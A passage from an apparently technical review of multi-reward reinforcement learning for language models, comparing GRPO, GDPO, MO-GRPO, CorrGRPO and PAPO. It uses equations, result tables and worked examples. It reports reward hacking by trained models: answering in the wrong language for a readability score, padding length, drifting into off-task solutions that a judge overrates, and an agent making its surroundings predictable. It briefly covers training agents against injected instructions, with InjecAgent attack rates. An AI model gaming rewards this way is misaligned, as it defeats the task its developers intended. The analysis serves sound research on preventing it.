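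These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but their direction is consistent with how GDPO weights criteria. GDPO gives criteria with equal stated weights equal effective weights, so adding the error reward as a third criterion reduces the pass rate's share from a half to a third. Under GRPO, the new reward's influence depends on its spread, which shrinks as errors become rare. A developer who adds minor criteria under GDPO has to raise the weights of the major ones to keep their share.

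### Seven weighted rewards

*CorrGRPO* offers a comparison of GRPO and GDPO from a different research group, with more rewards and unequal weights. The task is writing Python programs, and the total reward is a weighted sum of seven scores:

| Score | Stated weight |
|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 0.60 |
| Structure resembles a reference program | 0.30 |
| Runs without errors | 0.25 |
| Runs faster than the reference program | 0.20 |
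| Correct response format | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 |

The training set has 2,641 problems, and each prompt gets eight responses. The models are four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. The next table gives the share of problems for which the model's program passes all tests, averaged over four benchmarks. The last row is the paper's own method.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
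|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.8% | 32.5% | 41.9% | 47.6% |
| Standard GRPO | 26.0% | 35.6% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| GDPO | 26.0% | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.9% |
| CorrGRPO | 28.1% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 51.5% |

GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7B. On the 228-problem benchmark that matches the training data, GDPO solved one more problem than GRPO at three sizes and three fewer at 3B. Its results on the other criteria were also mixed. Among programs that passed, the share that ran faster than the reference was five points higher under GDPO than under GRPO at 1.5B, but seven points lower at 3B and three lower at 7B.

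Whether the GDPO runs applied the stated weights matters a good deal here, and the paper's general formula for GDPO allows either weighted or unweighted sums. Suppose that in a group of eight, four programs pass all tests and one has a syntax error, which also stops it from compiling and running. Under standard GRPO, getting the syntax right would directly earn that program 0.35 points, compared with 0.60 for passing the tests. Under GDPO, the corresponding figures are 0.99 and 1.12 with the stated weights, and 8.5 and 1.9 without them. Without the weights, much of the training would therefore have gone toward correct syntax, and the near tie with GRPO would be weak evidence about GDPO as its designers intended it.

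Seven rewards are closer to a rubric than two or three, but programs compute all seven, as they do every reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A rubric for medical questions has 7 to 20 items, a language model scores them with some error, and in *RuACT* about 61% of prompt-criterion pairs had no spread. Results on code can't show how well GDPO works under these conditions.

### Changing only the shared divisor

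The CorrGRPO method replaces the covariances in GRPO's divisor with correlations, so that a criterion on a wide scale no longer dominates it. In the paper's illustration, one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance of the total, although it is almost unrelated to the other two. The advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\rho_{jk}}}.$$

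The double sum runs over all pairs of criteria that vary in the group, including each criterion paired with itself (correlation 1). As under GRPO, positive correlation between criteria weakens the update and negative correlation strengthens it.

In the tile example, the new divisor is 0.92, compared with 1.81 for GRPO. Responses 2 and 4 still tie for first place, but their advantages rise from +1.18 to +2.30. The paper's appendix proves that each group's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by one positive number, so quality still carries nearly seven times the weight of the bleach warning.

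The divisor has no units, so the advantages still reflect the size of the reward differences, as they do under centre-only GRPO. If only one criterion varies in a group, CorrGRPO and centre-only GRPO are identical. On the code task, this usually makes the updates weaker than GRPO's. For example, if four programs in a group of eight pass all tests and nothing else varies, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.94 and CorrGRPO gives ±0.30. The CorrGRPO models also kept more variety in their word choices for longer during training, particularly on code and on the agent task described below, and the paper suggests that this helps explain their stronger results. If so, a lower learning rate might give GRPO some of the same benefit.

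CorrGRPO has the highest average pass rate at every size, leading GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. At 7B, it solved 55 of the 228 test problems that match the training data, compared with 36 for GRPO and 37 for GDPO. The new divisor helped less when added to CISPO and DAPO, two methods that limit each update differently from GRPO. It raised the 7B average by 1.3 points for CISPO and 0.2 for DAPO. Without it, CISPO and DAPO already averaged 50.3% and 50.7%, about three points above GRPO and between one and two above GDPO, so the choice of training algorithm mattered more than separate normalization on this task.

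The paper also tested a combination of GDPO and CorrGRPO, which keeps GDPO's standardized scores and multiplies all advantages in a batch by one shared number. It should therefore behave much like GDPO with a slightly different learning rate, so the difference between their results gives a rough measure of noise. At 7B, the combination averaged 48.2% and GDPO averaged 48.9%, and on one benchmark they differed by 2.4 points. GDPO's average lead of 1.6 points over GRPO is only about twice the 0.7-point difference between these two nearly equivalent methods.

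On the other two tasks, the paper compares CorrGRPO only with GRPO. In tool calling, CorrGRPO's share of exactly correct test calls was 1.4 to 4.2 points higher, but the test set has just 80 examples, so the difference is only one to three examples. On API-Bank, a separate benchmark, CorrGRPO led by 1.1 to 3.9 points.

The third task trains agents to finish a user's job while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, with one pass/fail reward for each goal. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, the attack success rate fell from 8.8% to 5.5% for the smallest model, from 13.5% to 6.2% for the middle model and from 13.9% to 8.0% for the largest. On the benchmark used in training, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for the smallest model but barely changed for the other two.

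CorrGRPO only reweights prompts, and it gained as much over GRPO as GDPO did in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments. GDPO also reweights prompts, through its batch-wide divisor, so some of its gains may come from that reweighting rather than from the balance between criteria. A cleaner test would standardize each criterion, add the results and then divide each group's sums by their own standard deviation. This would change the balance between criteria relative to GRPO but keep the strength of each group's update the same. Neither paper's main comparison includes this method.

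### Four failed runs on a search agent

The least favourable evidence comes from a practitioner's book, Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which describes training Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Each response gets five scores: one for matching the reference answer (F1), one for grounding the answer in the search results, and three that discourage cost, redundant searches and unnecessary actions. Verma's best earlier run summed these scores, made the behaviour scores depend on how correct the answer was, and used Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps the model from settling too quickly on a few word choices. He then standardized each score separately and tried four variants.

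| Run | What it tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five scores, each standardized | Failed; best result not measured |
| G2 | Scores for the agent's search strategy | Unstable, crashed |
| G3 | Strategy scores gated on correctness | No learning; out of memory at about step 213 |
| G4 | A limited budget for the value of extra searches | No learning by about step 250 |

The evidence has several weaknesses. The book gives no benchmark scores for the four runs, and a crash and a memory failure ended two of them. Verma also calls his method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO, though both standardize each score within the group and then combine the results. The comparison run used gating and Clip-Cov, so a gap between it and G1 can't be attributed to standardization alone. The comparison run's accuracy is also uncertain, since it scored 66.7% on about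 36 general-knowledge questions but 44.0% and 55.6% in two later tests with 500 questions.

Verma blames the method's assumption that the scores are independent. In his account, F1, grounding and cost rise together, so standardizing them separately produces updates that partly cancel. But scores that favour the same responses reinforce each other after standardizing. Updates cancel only when scores favour different responses. For example, searching more helps an agent find the right answer but lowers the scores that discourage cost, redundancy and extra actions.

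Suppose that F1 correlates at 0.5 with grounding and at −0.5 with each of the other three scores, and that all five scores are weighted equally. Under the MO-GRPO formula, F1's correlation with the advantage is then proportional to 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. The three scores that discourage searching cancel the entire signal for better answers, which fits Verma's diagnosis that the F1 signal was diluted. A higher stated weight on F1 would restore some of that signal.

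## What separate normalization does and does not do against reward hacking

Reward hacking means that a model raises its measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Ichihara and colleagues present MO-GRPO as a remedy for one form of it. In this form, the developer adds up several rewards because no single one describes the task, and the model learns to maximize the reward with the widest spread while the others get worse. They argue that if all the rewards have the same spread, none can dominate the update, and the model cannot gain by maximizing one and abandoning the rest.

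The clearest example in the MO-GRPO paper is English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After GRPO training, a Llama model answered one request in English, scoring 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. After MO-GRPO training, it answered in Japanese, scoring 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. The English answer has the higher unweighted sum, 1.56 to 1.09.

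Suppose the English sentence appears in a group with seven Japanese translations that all score 0.40 and 0.69. Standard GRPO gives the English sentence the maximum advantage of +2.47. Under MO-GRPO, its advantages of +2.47 for readability and −2.47 for accuracy cancel, so the exploit gets a total advantage of zero.

Real translations vary more than this. If the seven Japanese responses have the same averages but vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.20 for readability and 0.065 for accuracy (roughly the spread of Llama's translations across literary texts), the English sentence's advantage is +1.61 under GRPO and +0.42 under MO-GRPO. Both are positive, so "cannot profit" is too strong. Separate normalization reduces the advantage of an exploit that lowers the score on another criterion, but whether the advantage stays positive depends on how large that drop is relative to the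 other criterion's usual spread.

### MO-GRPO's evidence

Ichihara and colleagues' simplest experiment is the simulated choice among 50 actions described earlier, in which the noisiest of three rewards dominated standard and centre-only GRPO. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the second harder to learn. Over five random seeds, with groups of eight, MO-GRPO improved all three rewards and found a better policy sooner than the other two methods.

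This experiment is a weak test for reward hacking because all three rewards favour the same actions, so a model that maximized one would maximize the others too. MO-GRPO helped because it gave more weight to the least noisy reward, which was also the most informative, but a criterion with a small spread can just as well be the least reliable.

The translation experiments test the claim more directly. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on texts from the 2021 to 2023 WMT translation competitions and tested them on the 2024 texts. The rewards were BLEURT for accuracy and jReadability for readability. For a measure not used in training, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. Each cell gives accuracy, readability and the win rate against the untrained model.

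| Method | Sarashina | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.66 / 0.70 / 50.0% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 50.0% | 0.65 / 0.67 / 50.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% |
| Centre-only GRPO | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |

Standard GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. Llama first learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. MO-GRPO kept accuracy at or above the untrained level and had the highest win rate on every model. On Sarashina, its accuracy of 0.69 nearly matched the 0.70 that GRPO reached when accuracy was the only reward.

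GRPO did well on the objective it was given, though. Its sum of the two scores is the highest for every model, at 1.50 for Llama against 1.35 for MO-GRPO. The developers wanted a balance between the scores that their raw units did not reflect, so this is an extreme case of the scale problem described earlier.

The win rates are harder to interpret. Qwen's rewards changed by at most 0.01 under MO-GRPO, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. With centre-only GRPO, neither reward changed and the win rate was still 69.6%. GPT-4o-mini must have been responding to differences the two rewards do not capture. Ichihara and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

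Centre-only GRPO gives the criteria the same balance within a group as standard GRPO, but it damaged the Japanese translations less, probably because the penalty for drifting from the reference model had the same coefficient in all the runs. The combined score had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so dividing by it made standard GRPO's rewards about five times as strong relative to the penalty. This difference in strength does not explain MO-GRPO's results. The standard deviation of MO-GRPO's advantages is $\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two criteria, so they are at least as large as GRPO's unless $\rho$ is below −0.5.

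The exploit grew with the group size. On Sarashina, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 with two responses per prompt to 0.87 with six, while its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's accuracy stayed at 0.68 or 0.69, and its readability at 0.75 or 0.76.

Results on two larger models were mixed. GRPO raised the readability of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering its accuracy, so there was no clear hacking to prevent. The accuracy of Llama3-8B fell from 0.59 to 0.57 under GRPO and rose to 0.62 under MO-GRPO. But Llama3-8B already scored 0.89 for readability before training, close to the 0.90 that the smaller Llama reached through reward hacking under GRPO. If Llama3-8B was already avoiding Japanese, MO-GRPO may not have stopped it, because readability stayed at 0.89.

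### Normalizing the reward or repairing it

In English-to-Chinese translation, the readability score TRank varied far more than accuracy, and Llama again learned to produce text in the wrong language, which scored well. Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the reward by giving a readability score of 10 to any output that a language detector classed as non-Chinese. Lower scores are better, and ordinary translations scored around −2.5.

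| Method | Non-Chinese outputs, original reward | Win rate | Non-Chinese outputs, repaired reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Centre-only GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

With the original reward, separate normalization made a large difference. MO-GRPO did better than the untrained model, which already wrote some of its answers in the wrong language. Centre-only GRPO did not protect against reward hacking. TRank's standard deviation was 1 or more for most kinds of text, so dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward hardly changed the size of the update.

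With the repaired reward, most of the difference disappears. The remaining gap in non-Chinese outputs, 1.2% against 0.6%, is about ten sentences against five out of 851. The win rates differ by 2.5 points, which could be chance on a test set of about 1,000 texts. Repairing the reward raised GRPO's win rate by 38.3 points, and switching to MO-GRPO without the repair raised it by 38.5.

MO-GRPO limited this exploit without anyone having to know about it, whereas a developer can repair an exploit only after discovering it. But the repair removes the incentive itself and leaves fewer wrong-language outputs, even under standard GRPO. The two fixes also work well together. When one response in a group of eight gets the penalty, the penalty accounts for nearly all the spread in the total reward, so standard GRPO barely separates the other seven by accuracy. MO-GRPO keeps accuracy at full influence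 in that group, but it also caps the penalty. The penalized response's normalized readability score cannot fall below −2.47, however large the penalty is.

*Two is better than one* (2026) gives an independent example of one reward dominating another because of its scale. It trains models on two rewards that require no reference answers. The cluster-voting reward lies between 0 and 1, while self-certainty depends on the model's vocabulary size. Adding the rewards before normalizing lowered accuracy on later tasks, and self-certainty dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. The proposed method normalizes each reward separately, following GDPO.

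### Staying put as a solution

Ichihara and colleagues' final language experiment used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. One reward came from RM-Mistral-7B, a preference model that tends to favour longer answers. The other gave the full score to responses within 10% of a reference answer's length and proportionally less to shorter or longer ones.

| Method | Qwen: preference model | Qwen: length | Llama: preference model | Llama: length |
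|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.55 | 0.42 | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| Standard GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Centre-only GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 | 5.28 | 0.42 |

Both forms of GRPO improved the preference score but worsened the length score. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome because the two rewards conflict and both matter, so the best a model can do is stay close to its starting point.

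A critic could call it a failure to learn, since a developer could get nearly the same scores without training. The length scores could also be much higher. A score of 0.42 means a response is either 2.6 times as long as the reference or less than 40% as long. A model that learned the right length and kept its preference score would have been better on both counts.

Theorem 2 predicts the standstill because, with two criteria, each one's correlation with the advantage shrinks toward zero as they conflict more. MO-GRPO then gives the model little incentive to trade one criterion for the other, even when the developer would accept the trade. Ichihara and colleagues report no separate measure of answer quality for this task, so the experiment does not show whether users would prefer the unchanged model or the one with a higher preference score.

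### When the criterion itself is gameable

Separate normalization removes dominance through scale, but it does not stop a model from satisfying a criterion's wording without its intent, and it can increase the reward for doing so. Suppose that one tile response in eight contains a stock phrase that gets it a pass on a pass/fail criterion. If the totals have the same spread as in the tile example, this pass adds 0.55 to the response's advantage under standard GRPO and 2.83 under per-criterion normalization. Once every response contains the phrase, the criterion no longer rewards it, but nothing discourages it either. Liu and colleagues also found that the easiest reward tends to win out early in training, whatever its weight.

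When the reward is a single score, normalizing per criterion is the same as standard GRPO. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with a rubric score as the only reward. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, read the problem, a reference solution and the response, and gave 1 for a fully correct solution, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with fatal flaws.

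Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Then the responses became much longer and accuracy stopped rising. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the rubric score rose to its maximum of 1.0. Responses eventually reached about 6,500 tokens.

Tan and colleagues think that the judge occasionally gave points to long wrong answers, and that normalization within the group turned these points into positive advantages, so the model wrote more such answers. The collapsed model's responses fit this account. In all three samples for a divisibility problem, the model started correctly, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens it drifted into the same unrelated vector exercise and solved that instead. The rubric assigns 0 to a solution that does not address the problem.

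On 500 responses from the untrained model, the judge's scores matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 91.2% of the time. But training moves the model toward responses the judge overrates, so this agreement is weak evidence of how accurate the judge will be later in training.

### The remedy in PAPO

PAPO uses two rewards, correctness and the rubric score, and normalizes them separately. Unlike MO-GRPO, it restricts the second one to the responses with correct answers:

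$$A_i = z^{\text{correct}}_i + z^{\text{rubric}}_i.$$

Tan and colleagues compute $z^{\text{correct}}$ over the whole group. They compute $z^{\text{rubric}}$ from the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses only, and set it to zero for wrong answers and in groups with fewer than two correct ones. A long wrong answer therefore gains no advantage from its rubric score. When every answer in a group is correct, the rubric score still separates careful solutions from careless ones, whereas a reward for correctness alone gives no signal. With only the correctness reward, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while under PAPO it stayed near 44%.

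Two other variants help show what each part contributes. One multiplies correctness by the rubric score and normalizes the product, and the other normalizes the two rewards separately over all eight responses.

| Reward | OlympiadBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.3% |
| Correctness × rubric score | 46.7% |
| Separate normalization, rubric score over all responses | 49.6% |
| Separate normalization, rubric score over correct responses (PAPO) | 51.3% |

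In the third row, ordinary per-criterion normalization does almost as well as PAPO, but Tan and colleagues set the rubric score of wrong answers to 0 in this variant too. The reward is therefore still gated on correctness, and a generous judge cannot raise it for a wrong answer. The comparison shows that separate normalization helps a gated rubric score more than multiplication does. It doesn't show whether ordinary per-criterion normalization would do as well if wrong answers kept their rubric scores.

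Tan and colleagues attribute the weak result of multiplication partly to groups in which all answers are correct and have similar rubric scores. But in such a group, the product is simply the rubric score, and all three gated variants give the same advantages. They differ only in mixed groups. In a group with four wrong answers, two correct ones with a rubric score of 0.5 and two with a score of 1, the advantages are:

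| Variant | Wrong | Correct, rubric 0.5 | Correct, rubric 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | −0.85 | +0.28 | +1.41 |
| Separate, all responses | −1.78 | +1.22 | +2.35 |
| Separate, correct responses only | −0.94 | +0.07 | +1.80 |

PAPO gives the most weight to the quality of reasoning among correct answers, and the variant over all responses gives the most to correctness. The product lies between them but has the lowest accuracy of the three, so the balance between the two rewards can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. The variants also differ in the overall size of their advantages.

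PAPO did better than correctness alone in 28 of 30 comparisons, which covered five models and six benchmarks with three random seeds each. Its average lead across the six benchmarks was between 3.1 and 5.3 points.

### Equal influence did not prevent a collapse

The most direct test of the reward-hacking claim is a control experiment in the same paper. Tan and colleagues replaced the rubric score with response length, which any model can maximize. They normalized length only among correct answers in one run and over the whole group in another. The second run is ordinary per-criterion normalization with two equally weighted criteria. They also tried random scores for the correct answers.

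| Signal added to correctness | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Rubric score, correct answers only (PAPO) | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random scores, three levels, correct answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Response length, correct answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Response length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

With length normalized over the whole group, the two criteria had equal influence whenever both varied, but the model still abandoned correctness. A likely reason is that correctness often did not vary. When every answer in a group was right or every answer was wrong, length alone determined the update. As longer answers became less accurate, more groups would have had no correct answer, and more updates would have rewarded only length.

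This is one run with a deliberately bad criterion, and standard GRPO might have collapsed as well, but the result still contradicts the general claim. Giving two criteria equal influence within a group does not prevent a model from maximizing one and neglecting the other, if the other is often saturated. Applying the length criterion only to correct answers prevented the collapse, but accuracy still ended below that of training on correctness alone. Gating stops wrong answers from earning reward for length, but it does not fix a bad criterion.

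### Small rewards when every attempt fails

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* examines this loop in far more detail, but with standard GRPO and rewards computed by programs. It covers 74 training runs, many with preregistered predictions. Its main task is ALFWorld, where the model does household tasks through text commands and receives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

At each step, the model also predicts a few features of what it will observe next, such as its location. A program checks the prediction and gives a small reward if accuracy has improved since the previous step, or a small penalty if it has declined. These extra rewards total at most 0.1 per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success, so they look harmless.

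They are harmful under standard GRPO because, early in training, all four attempts in a group often fail. The attempts then receive the same task reward, so almost all the remaining differences in reward come from the predictions. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these tiny differences count as much as large ones. In this set-up, GRPO pools every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values, which allows a single advantage as large as 14. The measured advantages in all-fail groups were between 5 and 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

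The models learned to make their surroundings predictable. At all three sizes tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, prediction accuracy rose to 100% and task success fell to zero. A collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and mostly repeated its previous action. Because the size of the extra reward cancels out of the advantage in these groups, a coefficient of 0.01 led to the same collapse as 0.1. After the collapse, removing the division did not help the model recover within 50 more steps, because no attempt succeeded and it had nothing to learn from.

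The table compares several versions on the 4-billion-parameter model. The first results column averages the last six checks during training, and the second gives the result of a test on 140 games after training.

| Extra reward and normalization | Success near the end of training | Success in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard GRPO | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, standard GRPO | 1.0% | 0.7% |
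| Prediction reward, all-fail groups removed | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, centre-only GRPO | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| None, centre-only GRPO | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Random reward, standard GRPO | 23.4% | – |

Centring without dividing by the group's standard deviation restored success to the baseline, but the prediction reward still gave no benefit. Removing the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse. So did dividing by a standard deviation over the whole batch, which suggests that dividing by the group's own standard deviation caused the collapse.

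The random reward is the most useful control for hacking because it had the same variance per step as the prediction reward, but the model could not influence it. Success fell by 26 points under the random reward but never settled at zero. High variance in the wrong reward is therefore enough to cause serious damage, but success collapsed completely only when the model could also raise the reward through its own behaviour. Even these two conditions together do not guarantee a collapse, since two other rewards met both without causing one.

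In its GDPO-style version, the study normalized the prediction reward separately and limited its contribution to 0.1. This prevented the collapse, but final test success was lower than without the extra reward in both random seeds (27.9% against 42.9% and 32.1% against 40.7%). When every attempt in a group fails, separate normalization still scales even the smallest differences in prediction up to a fixed strength, whereas centring alone lets their influence shrink with their size.

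The evidence is limited because most versions ran with one random seed, all the main comparisons used one family of models, and training lasted a quarter as long as usual. The 140-game test has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. The collapse under standard GRPO is much larger than that and recurred at every model size, but the downside of separate normalization is less certain.

Every response in a group can fail the rubric criteria that matter most, and *RuACT* often found criteria that every response failed. Under standard GRPO, a minor criterion that still varies, such as a clear layout, can then determine the whole update. Under GDPO, the criterion's stated weight limits its influence, but the model still learns to improve the layout of answers that fail on substance. If the developer gates the layout criterion on the important ones, as PAPO gates the rubric score on correctness,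 these groups produce no update until some response passes the important criteria.

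## Keeping separate normalization from amplifying judge noise

A judge's mistakes can steer an update even when the model isn't exploiting them. Per-criterion normalization magnifies small score differences between responses, so if those differences are judge errors, the update follows them as strongly as it would follow real differences in quality.

### One wrong verdict

Suppose that $n$ responses all get the same score on a criterion except one, which scores lower by some gap $d$. The mean lies $d/n$ below the common score, the sample standard deviation is $d/\sqrt{n}$, and the standardized score of the odd response is

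$$z = \frac{-d\,(n-1)/n}{d/\sqrt{n}} = -\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

When all but one response in a group get the same score, normalization removes the size of the gap between them. In a group of eight where seven responses score 8, the eighth gets −2.47 after normalization and the others get +0.35 each, whether the judge gave the eighth 0 or 7.9. The low-scoring response would get −1.50 in a group of four and −3.75 in a group of sixteen.

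Standard GRPO also amplifies a single odd verdict when it normalizes the total reward and nothing else in the group varies. With several criteria, differences on the others usually dilute that verdict. Per-criterion normalization removes this protection because it rescales each criterion before the criteria are summed.

Such verdicts are common even with an accurate judge. If every response meets a criterion and the judge wrongly fails 2% of responses, independently of each other, a group of eight contains at least one false fail with probability $1 - 0.98^8$, or 15%. In those groups, the criterion varies only because of judge error. With ten such criteria in a rubric, 80% of groups contain at least one false fail. If responses really fail a criterion 0.5% of the time, those failures make it vary in only 4% of groups of eight. If the same judge catches all the real failures but also wrongly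 fails 2% of responses, four out of five fails it reports are wrong.

Suppose response 4 in the tile example did include the bleach warning, but the judge missed it. The table shows the response's advantage with and without this error.

| Method | Correct verdict | False fail | Rank in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-normalize | +1.50 | +1.18 | first, then tied for first |
| Per-criterion normalization | +0.49 | −1.98 | second, then last |
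| Per-criterion, divisor at least 0.5 | +0.49 | −1.26 | second, then last |

The error lowers the advantage by 0.32 under sum-then-normalize and by 2.47 under per-criterion normalization. The larger drop turns the second-best response in the group into the one the update discourages most. If response 4 had really left out the warning, the numbers in the third column would be the same, and per-criterion normalization would arguably be right. The scores of a single group can't distinguish a judge error from a real omission.

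### How much of the spread is real

The pass rate largely determines whether a fail is more likely to be real or a mistake. Let $t$ be 1 if a response truly meets a criterion and 0 if not, let $p$ be the true pass rate, and suppose that the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$ in either direction. The expected score given the truth is $e + (1-2e)\,t$. The variance of the score $s$ then splits into a part that comes from true differences and a part that comes from judge errors:

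$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \underbrace{(1-2e)^2\,p(1-p)}_{\text{true differences}} + \underbrace{e(1-e)}_{\text{judge errors}}.$$

The error part doesn't depend on the pass rate, but the true part shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%. With $e$ at 2%, the error part is 0.0196. At a pass rate of 50%, the true part is 0.2304, or 92% of the total. At 98%, it is 0.0181, or 48%.

| True pass rate | Judge errs 2% of the time | Errs 5% | Errs 10% |
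|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 81% | 64% |
| 80% | 88% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 69% | 45% | 25% |
| 98% | 48% | 25% | 12% |
| 99% | 32% | 14% | 7% |

Each cell gives the share of the variance, over many responses, that comes from true differences. The formula is symmetric, so a criterion that nearly every response fails is as vulnerable to judge noise as one that nearly every response passes.

Normalization scales the true part and the error part by the same factor, so it doesn't change these shares, but it does change how much of the error reaches the sum. In large groups, each standardized criterion contributes a variance of 1. If the judge makes errors 2% of the time, those errors account for 0.08 of that variance at a pass rate of 50% and 0.52 at 98%. Under sum-then-normalize, a pass/fail criterion contributes the same small amount of error variance at either pass rate. Most of the extra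 noise from per-criterion normalization therefore comes from criteria that the model has nearly mastered.

Independent errors average out over many groups, but errors that depend on some feature of the response do not. Suppose a judge misses the bleach warning more often in long answers. Once every response includes the warning, scores on that criterion differ only because of these errors, and the update trains the model to write shorter answers, even if the model isn't deliberately gaming the criterion. In the tile group, this bias would affect the update about five times as strongly under per-criterion normalization as under sum-then-normalize.

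### What studies of one noisy reward add

Most research on noise and normalization concerns a single reward, so it carries over to criteria only by analogy. Per-criterion normalization standardizes each criterion's scores the way standard GRPO standardizes the total, but it then adds the standardized scores together, which none of these studies does.

The case for leaving small spreads small has a simple mathematical basis. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, study agents that act over several turns and use advantages that are centred but not divided by a standard deviation. Writing $g_i$ for the log-probability gradient of response $i$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

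$$\Big\|\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\, g_i\Big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \|g_i\|^2}.$$

For centred advantages, the first factor on the right is the standard deviation of the reward within the group, so a prompt whose responses barely differ in reward can produce only a small update. Dividing by the standard deviation sets that factor to about 1 for every group, so groups with little spread are no longer limited to small updates. Normalizing each criterion separately in this way gives a criterion with almost no spread the same upper limit on its update as one with a large spread.

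*RAGEN-2* also sorts prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and finds that the gradient from the task reward grows with the variance, while the gradient from the penalties that regularize training stays flat. It isn't clear how small the task gradient gets when the variance is lowest, because the main text describes it as nearly vanishing and a figure caption describes it as substantial and almost uninformative. The paper proposes ranking prompts by reward variance and training only on the top ones, up to a chosen share of the total variance. Applied to criteria, this filter would first drop those with rare failures. In a group of eight, a pass/fail criterion with one failure has a variance of 0.125, the lowest possible above zero, compared with 0.286 for an even split.

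Noise does not necessarily reverse learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a pass/fail reward from an unreliable checker. On average, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by

$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma},$$

where TPR is the share of correct responses that the checker passes, FPR the share of incorrect ones that it passes, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noisy reward. While the numerator is positive, the model keeps improving, only more slowly. If it is negative, the model gets worse. The experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, showed the predicted switch near zero.

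For the earlier example, with 2% errors and a true pass rate of 98%, this formula gives an advantage gap of 4.95, compared with 7.14 for a perfect judge. The criterion keeps 69% of its signal, which is the square root of the 48% in the table, so the update still favours real warnings over missing ones. False fails also slow the last stage of learning. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of incorrect responses eventually shrinks like $1/t^2$ in training time $t$ if the checker never fails a correct response, and like $1/t$ otherwise, because those false fails keep the standard deviation from shrinking.

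This result is reassuring for one criterion with random errors, but it doesn't cover how those errors disturb learning on the other criteria in the sum. It also doesn't apply once every response meets the criterion, because the checker then has no incorrect responses to distinguish from correct ones.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their rate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with the share of three unit tests passed as the reward. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table shows the final scores on 90 validation problems, using the correct tests.

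| What was flipped | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results of a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests of one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

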